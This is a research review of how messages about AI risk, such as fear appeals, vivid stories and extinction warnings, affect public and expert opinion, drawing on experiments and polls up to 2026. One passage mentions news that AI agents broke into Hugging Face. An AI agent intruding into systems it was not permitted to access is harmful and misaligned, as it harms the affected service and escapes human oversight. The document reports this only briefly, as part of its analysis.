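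He objects to researchers who use these answers in papers and talks. He describes a presentation, supposedly about responsible AI, that consisted of little more than screenshots of stupid answers. Such screenshots take up time the speaker could have spent on real harms, and make the real harms shown beside them look frivolous. They also make the search for failures look like mischief, although researchers have systematic methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

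Sarkar goes too far when he says that treating these answers as failures is simply wrong. His own collection includes a question about how to clean a rescued pigeon, which the system answered with instructions that included removing the head. Someone who had rescued a pigeon might really ask that. A system that confuses washing a live bird with preparing one for cooking has a real weakness, even if most people who shared the screenshot did so for fun. Sarkar accepts that less obvious mistakes can mislead people who sincerely want an answer, and those would be better examples for a talk about risk.

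The same mistake can also lead one person to decide that AI is too stupid to be dangerous and another that it is too unreliable to be in charge of anything. But a system's worst work reveals little about its best. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" for models that could solve complex maths problems but wrongly answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9.

A mistake like miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" can reassure people about AI only until developers fix it. By October 2024, someone had posted a screenshot of a model counting them correctly, with a sarcastic caption announcing that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

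## Do vivid stories and frightening messages raise concern about AI risk?

Researchers have argued for more than sixty years about whether frightening people makes them act. Most of their experiments test health and safety messages, on topics such as smoking, cancer or drunk driving. Campaigners who warn about AI also have to choose between alarming and calmer messages, but only a handful of experiments have tested messages about AI.

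### When does fear work?

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories meant to prevent heavy drinking, describes the extended parallel process model, a widely used theory of how people respond to fear appeals. According to the model, people can control the danger by doing what the message recommends, or they can control their fear by resisting the message, for instance by telling themselves that it is exaggerated.

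Their choice depends largely on efficacy, which has two parts. Self-efficacy is people's belief that they can do what the message recommends, and response efficacy is their belief that doing it would help. A smoker who thinks she can quit, and that quitting would protect her, has a way to deal with the threat, but one who has failed five times may find it easier to ignore the message.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people in all. On average, the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw the more frightening message were 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended than those of the comparison group. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be closer to the recommendation about 58 percent of the time.

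That effect is modest given how much fear the messages caused. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, the frightening messages raised fear by a full standard deviation.

As the theory predicts, messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the stronger claim that a fear appeal without such a statement backfires. Results varied widely between experiments. In one on smoking, by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, a frightening message moved intentions by 0.81 standard deviations with an efficacy statement and not at all without one. In one on exercise, by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, the message without an efficacy statement did best, though each comparison involved only 40 women.

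Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the meta-analysis, advised against relying on fear alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she thought teaching people the skills to change would usually work better.

AI risk has no obvious equivalent to getting vaccinated. A worried reader could phone her representative, and fear appeals worked better for actions that, like this one, people need to take only once. But she would also have to believe that the call would make a difference, and a message about a race between the world's richest companies gives her little reason to think so.

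Fear appeals also differ in whether they stress how bad a threat is or how likely it is to affect the reader personally. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only personal risk changed intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. A warning of extinction describes an extremely severe threat, but readers may not feel personally at risk.

Even for health messages, there is less evidence about actions than about opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference.

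### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk than smoking is, because one person can do little about either. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging people to care about climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One group read a "doom and gloom" text about its consequences, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

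Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about meat and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any of the other ten methods, and raised it even among people who doubted climate change. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned, and it lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

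The methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who had already spent several extra minutes on a survey may not have wanted to sort numbers. Some of the reductions remained, however, when the researchers adjusted for time. The task was also better at detecting harm than benefit, because 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages and couldn't have done more. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a text about a huge problem may also make planting a few trees seem pointless, which would be a failure of response efficacy.

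*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, a later analysis of 5,167 people who read the gloomy text, seems to contradict this. The text made readers more angry, afraid and guilty, among other emotions, and these emotions predicted *increases* in every outcome, including the online task. But the researchers could assign people to read the text, not to feel the emotions. People who already care about the climate probably feel worse when they read about it and also plant more trees. The comparison with the control group is better evidence of the text's effect.

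### Before and after a warning

Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, ran one of the first such studies on AI. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys in which 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video in early 2023. These included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race and a video presented as Elon Musk's "last warning".

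Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Both times, they also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction, and 40 percent of participants ranked AI higher in the second list or added it.

The study had no control group, so some of this increase may have nothing to do with the arguments. People who have just watched a video about AI will think of AI when asked to list threats to humanity, whether or not the video convinced them. They can also guess what the researchers hope to hear. The study also counted any rise as a success. If 20 out of 50 people changed their answers at random, about 10 would go up, and those 10 would be counted as evidence that the video raised awareness in a fifth of its viewers.

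Videos raised awareness more than articles did. This may be because the videos were more vivid, or because they featured Musk and Hawking and viewers trusted famous people.

### Fear or hope?

A master's student at Oxford, who posted her results online as Johanna, added a control group. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or no article. All three articles explained that powerful future systems could lead to catastrophe, through misuse or because people lost control of them. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

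The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a 7-point scale, 2 percent of the control group rated the risk extremely high, compared with 9 percent of those who read the frightening article. Those readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely low.

The frightening article also increased support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development the most. But readers found it less credible, which partly offset its effect on how risky they thought AI was.

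Tone mattered less for support for regulation. People who read any of the articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency for AI, like the one that approves medicines. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three weren't statistically significant. An automatic summary posted under the results nevertheless stated that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. With about 300 people in each group, a difference of less than about 0.16 standard deviations would usually not be statistically significant, so the effects of the three articles could still differ a little in either direction.

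People who expected regulation to work supported it more, and this seemed to partly explain why the hopeful article did as well as the frightening one. This fits the theory of fear appeals, because the hopeful article gave readers some reason to think the danger could be reduced. But Johanna didn't separately vary whether people expected regulation to work, and people who like government agencies will probably both expect it to work and want more of it.

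The study also used only one article of each kind. The frightening one may have been better written or had stronger examples, and a second frightening article might have done worse. Johanna called the work "highly imperfect" and said that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Her result on perceived risk is still more convincing than a rise between two surveys, because the control group answered the same questions.

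### One victim or many?

Tabi Ward tested vividness more directly in her honours thesis. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises the experiment, in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

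Every story raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it slightly more than those that used statistics, by 0.06 points (b = −0.06, with the statistical version coded higher). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but in a sample this large, that p-value implies an effect of at most about 0.11 standard deviations, roughly half of what researchers conventionally call small. About 53 percent of the time, a reader of a single-victim story would be more worried than a reader of a statistical one.

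Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and this accounted for about two-thirds of the difference (0.04 of the 0.06 points). The rest was too small to distinguish from zero, so Ward and her colleagues concluded that vividness explained the effect. They write in one caption that readers found the single-victim stories *less* vivid, but this is probably a mistake, since the reported effect through vividness has the opposite sign.

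These numbers don't fully support the advice to "make it vivid." Replacing statistics with a single victim changes more than a story's vividness, as psychologists pointed out in 1982, and readers may have called a story vivid because it worried them. Concern also rose after the statistical stories, so a writer with good figures but no victim to describe loses very little.

Most of the stories in the experiment were about present harms with real victims, which extinction doesn't have yet. But the most compelling story was about an imaginary future victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, while the others came from news reports. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to write about dangers that haven't happened, although a nerve agent may have worried readers for other reasons.

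Ward and colleagues also recommend replacing a puzzle used in AI safety, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, with a scenario in which AIs earn money and rent computers until there are billions of AIs. The second scenario is easier to follow, but neither has an identifiable victim, and the experiment didn't test either one.

### "Everyone dies"

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. The title is a very stark warning, but it isn't vivid, because it gives readers nothing to picture.

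Trippenbach and colleagues think such a message will catch people's attention, but that most of them will then dismiss it. They base this on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death respond by defending their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Someone who sees technology as progress might therefore hold that view more firmly after reading the title. They add that people in AI safety are poor judges of how others will react, because warnings of death drew many of them to the subject.

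They didn't test the title, and research on other messages about death gives their argument little support. Of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis, 89 involved messages that used the word "death". Tannenbaum and colleagues used them to test three predictions of terror management theory:

- Mentioning death should make a message more effective when it recommends something that boosts self-esteem, such as dieting.
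- It should make a message less effective when it asks people to give up something that boosts self-esteem, such as tanning.
- It should work better after a delay, because people's first response is to argue with the message.

The data supported none of them. The third is closest to Trippenbach and colleagues' prediction that people will reject the book's title soon after noticing it.

The test counted a message about AIDS or smoking as not mentioning death if it didn't contain the word "death", although most readers would have thought of death anyway. If both groups of messages reminded people of dying, a real difference between them would be hard to detect. People in an experiment also have to read what they are given, whereas someone in a bookshop can ignore a book.

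Trippenbach and colleagues themselves provide a counterexample. They count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war in which millions of people die, as a success in changing opinion and policy. They explain that nuclear war didn't seem abstract to viewers in 1983, who had lived through the Second World War or grown up with pictures of Hiroshima. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the deaths didn't put viewers off. If anything, it suggests that the trouble with messages about AI extinction is that people can't relate them to anything they know.

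The book's title may have a bigger problem with efficacy, the reader's sense of being able to avert the threat, than with its mention of death. Health campaigns tell smokers that they may die unless they quit, which is something smokers can do themselves. The title also implies that everyone can live if nobody builds the machine, but almost none of its readers were going to build one. They have to persuade other people not to, and the title doesn't explain how.

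### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, about half of those who attended, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

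In one question, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median, or middle, answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. Because people chose among only seven ranges, the median could only stay the same or jump to another range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

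The people who moved were mostly those who knew least about the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

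The experts were probably less affected because they had already heard the arguments. They had room to raise their estimates, since the newcomers hadn't started lower. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, too few to show that the event made experts less worried.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the overall pattern is 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up as if they were equally likely to move up or down. The pattern is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but politeness could still explain some of it. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and without a control group nobody can tell how much this contributed to the shift. Soares also gave the talk himself and co-wrote the study.

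The audience was also not typical. Before the event, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. People who found the title ridiculous or too upsetting had probably stayed home. The event therefore can't show whether most people dismiss the title, but it suggests that curious newcomers who hear the argument and the objections to it often become more worried.

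### Does it matter whether an AI "thinks"?

Musk's demon and Hollywood's robots have minds, and even sober articles often describe AI systems in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes how people see AI. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans and gave them seven or eight pages to read, and 815 passed a test on the reading.

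Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites like Netflix. The researchers edited each explanation into two versions, one stating that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. This comes close to equivalency framing, in which the same information is presented in different words.

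The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who should be blamed for harm, whether people might lose control of AI and whether it would replace doctors and teachers. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on one. A small effect could still build up over years of reading such language, and a single session wouldn't detect it.

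A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. One excerpt compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe.

The researchers measure the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society.

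The result for safety testing is less reliable than that figure suggests. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading to avoid repetition, but they gave everyone the questions in the same order. If the later questions were more likely to draw doubtful answers, measured confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The question about AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem.

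More surprisingly, the packet didn't clearly change people's views on whether humans could lose control of AI. The result may be inconclusive because only 97 people read the packet and the questions again differed. But a frightening text may also leave people with a general dislike of AI without strengthening their belief in the particular danger it describes. A campaigner who wants people to understand loss of control would have to ask about it separately.

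Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's content may matter more than its style. Their results fit this, but they didn't compare the Doomsday packet with a dry text about the same dangers, so its alarming tone may have contributed to its effect. Johanna's articles differed in content as well as tone, since only the hopeful one described efforts to reduce the risk. An experiment that gave readers the same facts about extinction in a frightening and a calm version would help separate the effects of tone and content.

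Public awareness of AI risk has also grown since the first of these studies. When Existential Risk Observatory asked people in 2023 to name three likely causes of human extinction, fewer than 10 percent mentioned AI or robots. In a comment under Johanna's post, a member of the Observatory put awareness at 7 percent in early 2023 and 12 percent by the middle of that year. Concern has changed less. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people in various polls up to 2025 were worried about losing control of AI, with no clear upward trend.

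If the Harvard results apply more widely, an argument changes people's views most when it is new to them, so the articles and videos of 2023 would probably have a smaller effect now. But a frightening article may seem more credible to people who have read in the news that AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The public learned of the break-in two months after Hou and colleagues finished recruiting.

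## How do warnings of extinction compare with warnings about jobs, children and bias?

Anyone who warns about AI has to choose a danger as well as a tone. A campaigner with one minute on local radio can talk about human extinction, lost jobs, chatbots that harm teenagers or biased hiring software, but not all four. Some critics think choosing extinction does damage because it draws attention away from harm AI already causes. Other people, including some who fear extinction, think it wastes her minute because the subject doesn't move listeners to act.

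### The charge of distraction

In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The journal Nature responded with an editorial against such warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public, quotes the editorial's advice to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

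The critics argue that attention is limited and that extinction has an unfair advantage in competing for it. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which reports interviews with specialists, quotes one who said that books like Bostrom's contain "wonderful stories". The specialist added that these stories make extinction easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. A newspaper that prints a story about robots may have no room for one about a woman whose job application a biased program rejected, in which case her representative in parliament never hears about her.

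*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* also applies the charge to rich and poor countries. It argues that people who put extinction first overlook those already suffering, for example from the online misinformation that was a problem in Kenya even before language models.

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) renewed the charge that such warnings are a distraction, calling them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage that AI already does. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties.

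These arguments all depend on the claim that talk of extinction causes neglect of present harms, which is harder to show than it sounds. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Critics have to show that an effect exists, that talk of extinction produced it, and that it reduces the effort people put into addressing present harms. For example, investment in AI and fear of extinction both grew after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both, though the fear may have attracted the investment.

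### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content rather than style.

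Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 (US) | Study 2 (US and UK) | Study 3 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
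| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(Study 3 also asked about capability on a ten-point scale, with weaker results.)

If the headlines distracted people, the six figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look statistically significant even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both increases in the first row remained significant after the correction, as did the increase of 0.18 in the second. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05.

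That fall supports the critics more than the article's title suggests. A biased hiring program may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the effect didn't reappear in Study 3, three weeks later, and that study's figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. A few headlines about extinction are therefore unlikely to make Americans care much less about present harms.

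The increase of 0.18 hints at the opposite, that worries about AI tend to grow together. This makes sense, because someone who reads that engineers can't fully control their most powerful systems has a new reason to distrust the software that screens job applications. But the experiments tested only one direction, so they don't show whether headlines about bias make people less concerned about extinction.

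### Likelier, but not necessarily more frightening

Participants also thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. The University of Zurich announced the study in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where a picture caption turned this into "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival".

The ratings don't quite show that, because Hoes and Gilardi's main questions were about capability, likelihood and impact, none of which is the same as fear. A homeowner can think a burglary is more likely than a fire and still be more afraid of the fire.

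Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, as about the same as that of present harms, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Part of the reason may be that the scale stops at 10, so someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

### Parliaments and funders have to choose

Institutions often have to give up work on an old concern to take up a new one, though individual readers can worry about both. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends six on runaway systems, it has four left for everything else, even if every member cares about bias as much as before. An experiment on individual readers can't detect this effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about Hoes and Gilardi's findings, which don't show what happens to funding, expertise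 and regulators' attention.

The evidence about institutions is thin and mostly dates from 2023. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk, which fits the charge that warnings of extinction draw attention away from other harms. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. A House of Lords committee even sided with the critics, saying that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

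Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant to the group. But interest in every aspect of AI was growing, and the League might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the charge himself, wrote in 2025 that he'd been wrong. He thought the distraction had not occurred, either in individual opinion or among the groups that try to influence policy. He said campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

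None of this fully answers Lennard, because her complaint is about what executives gain from changing the subject. Researchers could test it by tracking bills on data centres or classroom AI to see whether those bills stall when warnings of extinction dominate the news.

### Which message do people choose?

Some people who fear extinction have their own reason to talk about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand rules that would reduce all the risks of AI, including catastrophic ones. They argue that people will demand such rules sooner if campaigners talk about these subjects.

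In their message test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Bias was not a separate theme, though inequality is close to it.

The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions by picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

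Suppose a woman sees messages about jobs, children, bias and extinction, and chooses jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Her two choices rank the messages in five of the six possible pairs. They don't show whether she finds the message about children or the one about bias more compelling.

The simplest way to score a message is to count how often people chose it as the most compelling and subtract how often they chose it as the least compelling. If 100 people answered this woman's question, the result might be:

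| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Bias | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

MaxDiff has an advantage over ordinary ratings because it makes people choose between messages. If they rated each message out of ten, many would give everything an 8.

The drawback is that the scores always add up to zero, so one message can score higher only if another scores lower. Extinction could score −40 even if all four messages would persuade most people to sign a petition, and jobs could score +30 even if none of them would persuade anybody.

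In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, which suggests the exact wording mattered less for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower, with existential risk last.

Trippenbach and colleagues state in their abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Among the other themes, messages about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, and messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

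The score for weapons is a problem for the theory that people reject warnings of extinction because such warnings remind them of death, since weapons of mass destruction do that too. Perhaps people object more to the strangeness of a catastrophe than to its scale. The researchers attribute the score to world events that had put weapons on people's minds.

### Would the winning message get anyone to act?

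The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured only which messages respondents said they found compelling. The test also had no control group, so it can't show that even the winning message made anyone more likely to act.

The researchers' focus groups give a reason for doubt, because participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics. They often thought they were responsible for retraining or protecting their own position. Someone who reads that AI may take their job might therefore sign up for an evening course instead of writing to their senator.

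An average score can also obscure how a message affects the people a campaign most needs. In the invented example, extinction scored −40, but ten people found it the most compelling message. If two of those ten became full-time campaigners, while the 40 who preferred jobs did nothing, extinction would have been the better choice. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend concentrating on groups that are unusually likely to take political action, so a campaign following their advice would need to know how those groups respond.

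Trippenbach and colleagues are also advocates. They say in their summary that they hope to create the conditions for "successful regulatory change", and the result supports the strategy they recommend. With only three messages per theme, one or two weak messages could change a theme's rank. A more convincing test would have an independent group give each person one message at random, offer everyone the same petition and count the signatures.

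The choice of theme may also matter less for what people want governments to do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and randomly varied whether each proposal put innovation or safety first.

People chose the proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often. The preference was about equally strong for all three uses of AI, so people who fear for their jobs may want much the same priorities as people who fear autonomous weapons. People who thought AI was riskier preferred safety more strongly, but the researchers couldn't assign those opinions at random. They also didn't ask about rules to prevent extinction.

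### A majority sees a risk of extinction

Extinction may have come last in the message test, but most Americans now say the risk is at least moderate. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent.

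In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. His title goes further than the poll. Respondents judged the size of a risk, and someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified. "Moderate" is also vague, since it could mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. Politico could have used the same answers to report that only 37 percent of Americans saw more than a moderate risk.

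Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 percent say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That wording sets no deadline, whereas Hoes and Gilardi asked about the next ten years, so some people could consistently call extinction unlikely in their survey and a moderate risk in Politico's.

The timing probably also mattered. The interviews began the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and a researcher had just left the company, warning that AI could kill everyone. The message test took place eleven months earlier, and the extinction message might do better if someone repeated the test today.

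Other polls from the same autumn found widespread worry. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, which is the danger campaigners describe when they talk about loss of control.

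People who believe in the danger also don't always support drastic measures. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31 percent wanted to continue. Since 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, at least 15 percent of respondents saw that risk but didn't choose a pause. Many of them may prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent said development was going too fast.

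### How a common fear can rank low

Suppose 100 voters rate several issues from 1 to 10 by how much they care about them, and all of them give AI a 7 and the cost of living an 8. None of them would name AI as their most important issue, even though they all care a great deal about it. If a month of alarming news then raised their rating of AI to 9, all 100 would name it.

Real voters differ, so the change would be more gradual. But concern can still grow for years with little effect on salience, which can then rise quickly.

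In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this low ranking matters because politicians have little reason to follow public opinion on an issue that doesn't affect votes, which leaves officials and lobbyists to make most of the decisions.

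AI still wasn't one of the leading issues before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports for the polling company Gallup that the economy, health care and the war with Iran came first. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, 50 percent of 1,057 registered voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, 50 percent said the same of health care and 47 percent of the war. The margin of error was about 4 points, so the three were practically tied.

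Extinction may have an extra disadvantage as an election issue because the two parties' voters largely agree about it. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 percent of Donald Trump's. A shared fear won't help voters choose between candidates unless the candidates propose different things. Voters may also doubt that either candidate could do much about extinction, whereas they have some idea of what a tax cut would do.

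### The AI issue that reached the ballot

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, became an election issue in 2026, though they weren't one of the six themes in the message test. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters in its exit poll called them a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having a new one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had both made data centres central to their campaigns.

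More than half is a lot for an AI issue, but other issues scored higher. In early results from the same exit poll, which CBS News (2026) published separately, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same about the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

People who do nothing about extinction might still act against a planned data centre because they know where it will stand, worry about its effect on local resources, and may be able to object at a council meeting. In the language of fear appeals, they have both a threat and something they can do about it.

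People who oppose data centres don't necessarily fear extinction. Talking Points Memo described the two as "distinct channels of opposition" to AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, so general distrust of AI may contribute to both.

The election also bears on the claim that stories of an AI apocalypse are a distraction. Lennard complained in September that such stories encourage people to ignore data centres, but voters did not ignore data centres about seven weeks later, after a season full of these stories.

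## Does framing change the minds of AI experts?

AI researchers usually have an opinion on whether machines could outwit their makers, while voters can oppose a data centre without one. The researchers' opinions differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks the chance is effectively zero.

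Experts may respond to framing differently from the public because they know how the systems work. A single technical mistake in a vivid scenario can make them stop taking it seriously. They also want to keep their colleagues' respect, and many have already heard a caricature of the argument. When Field asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the film scenario in which AI becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans, which Russell also rejects.

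### Too silly for the computer science department

*Don't be silly* claims that computer science departments "implicitly banned" open discussion of human-level AI and often made outcasts of people who discussed it anyway. Even ten years ago, according to the essay, researchers called their work machine learning because they feared ridicule if they called it AI. But the essay doesn't name any of these departments or anyone who suffered for speaking up. And researchers may instead have used "machine learning" because it was the more precise name for what most of them did.

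The subject was no longer taboo by the time of Field's survey. Of the experts who answered, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. However, people who still found the subject silly may have ignored his emailed survey.

Some researchers also distrust the people who raise the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought a survey of 2,778 of their colleagues was biased toward alarm. The article adds that the group behind the survey had received money from Open Philanthropy, which is linked to effective altruism, a movement known for its worries about AI. Experts who share this distrust may discount even a dry, careful warning.

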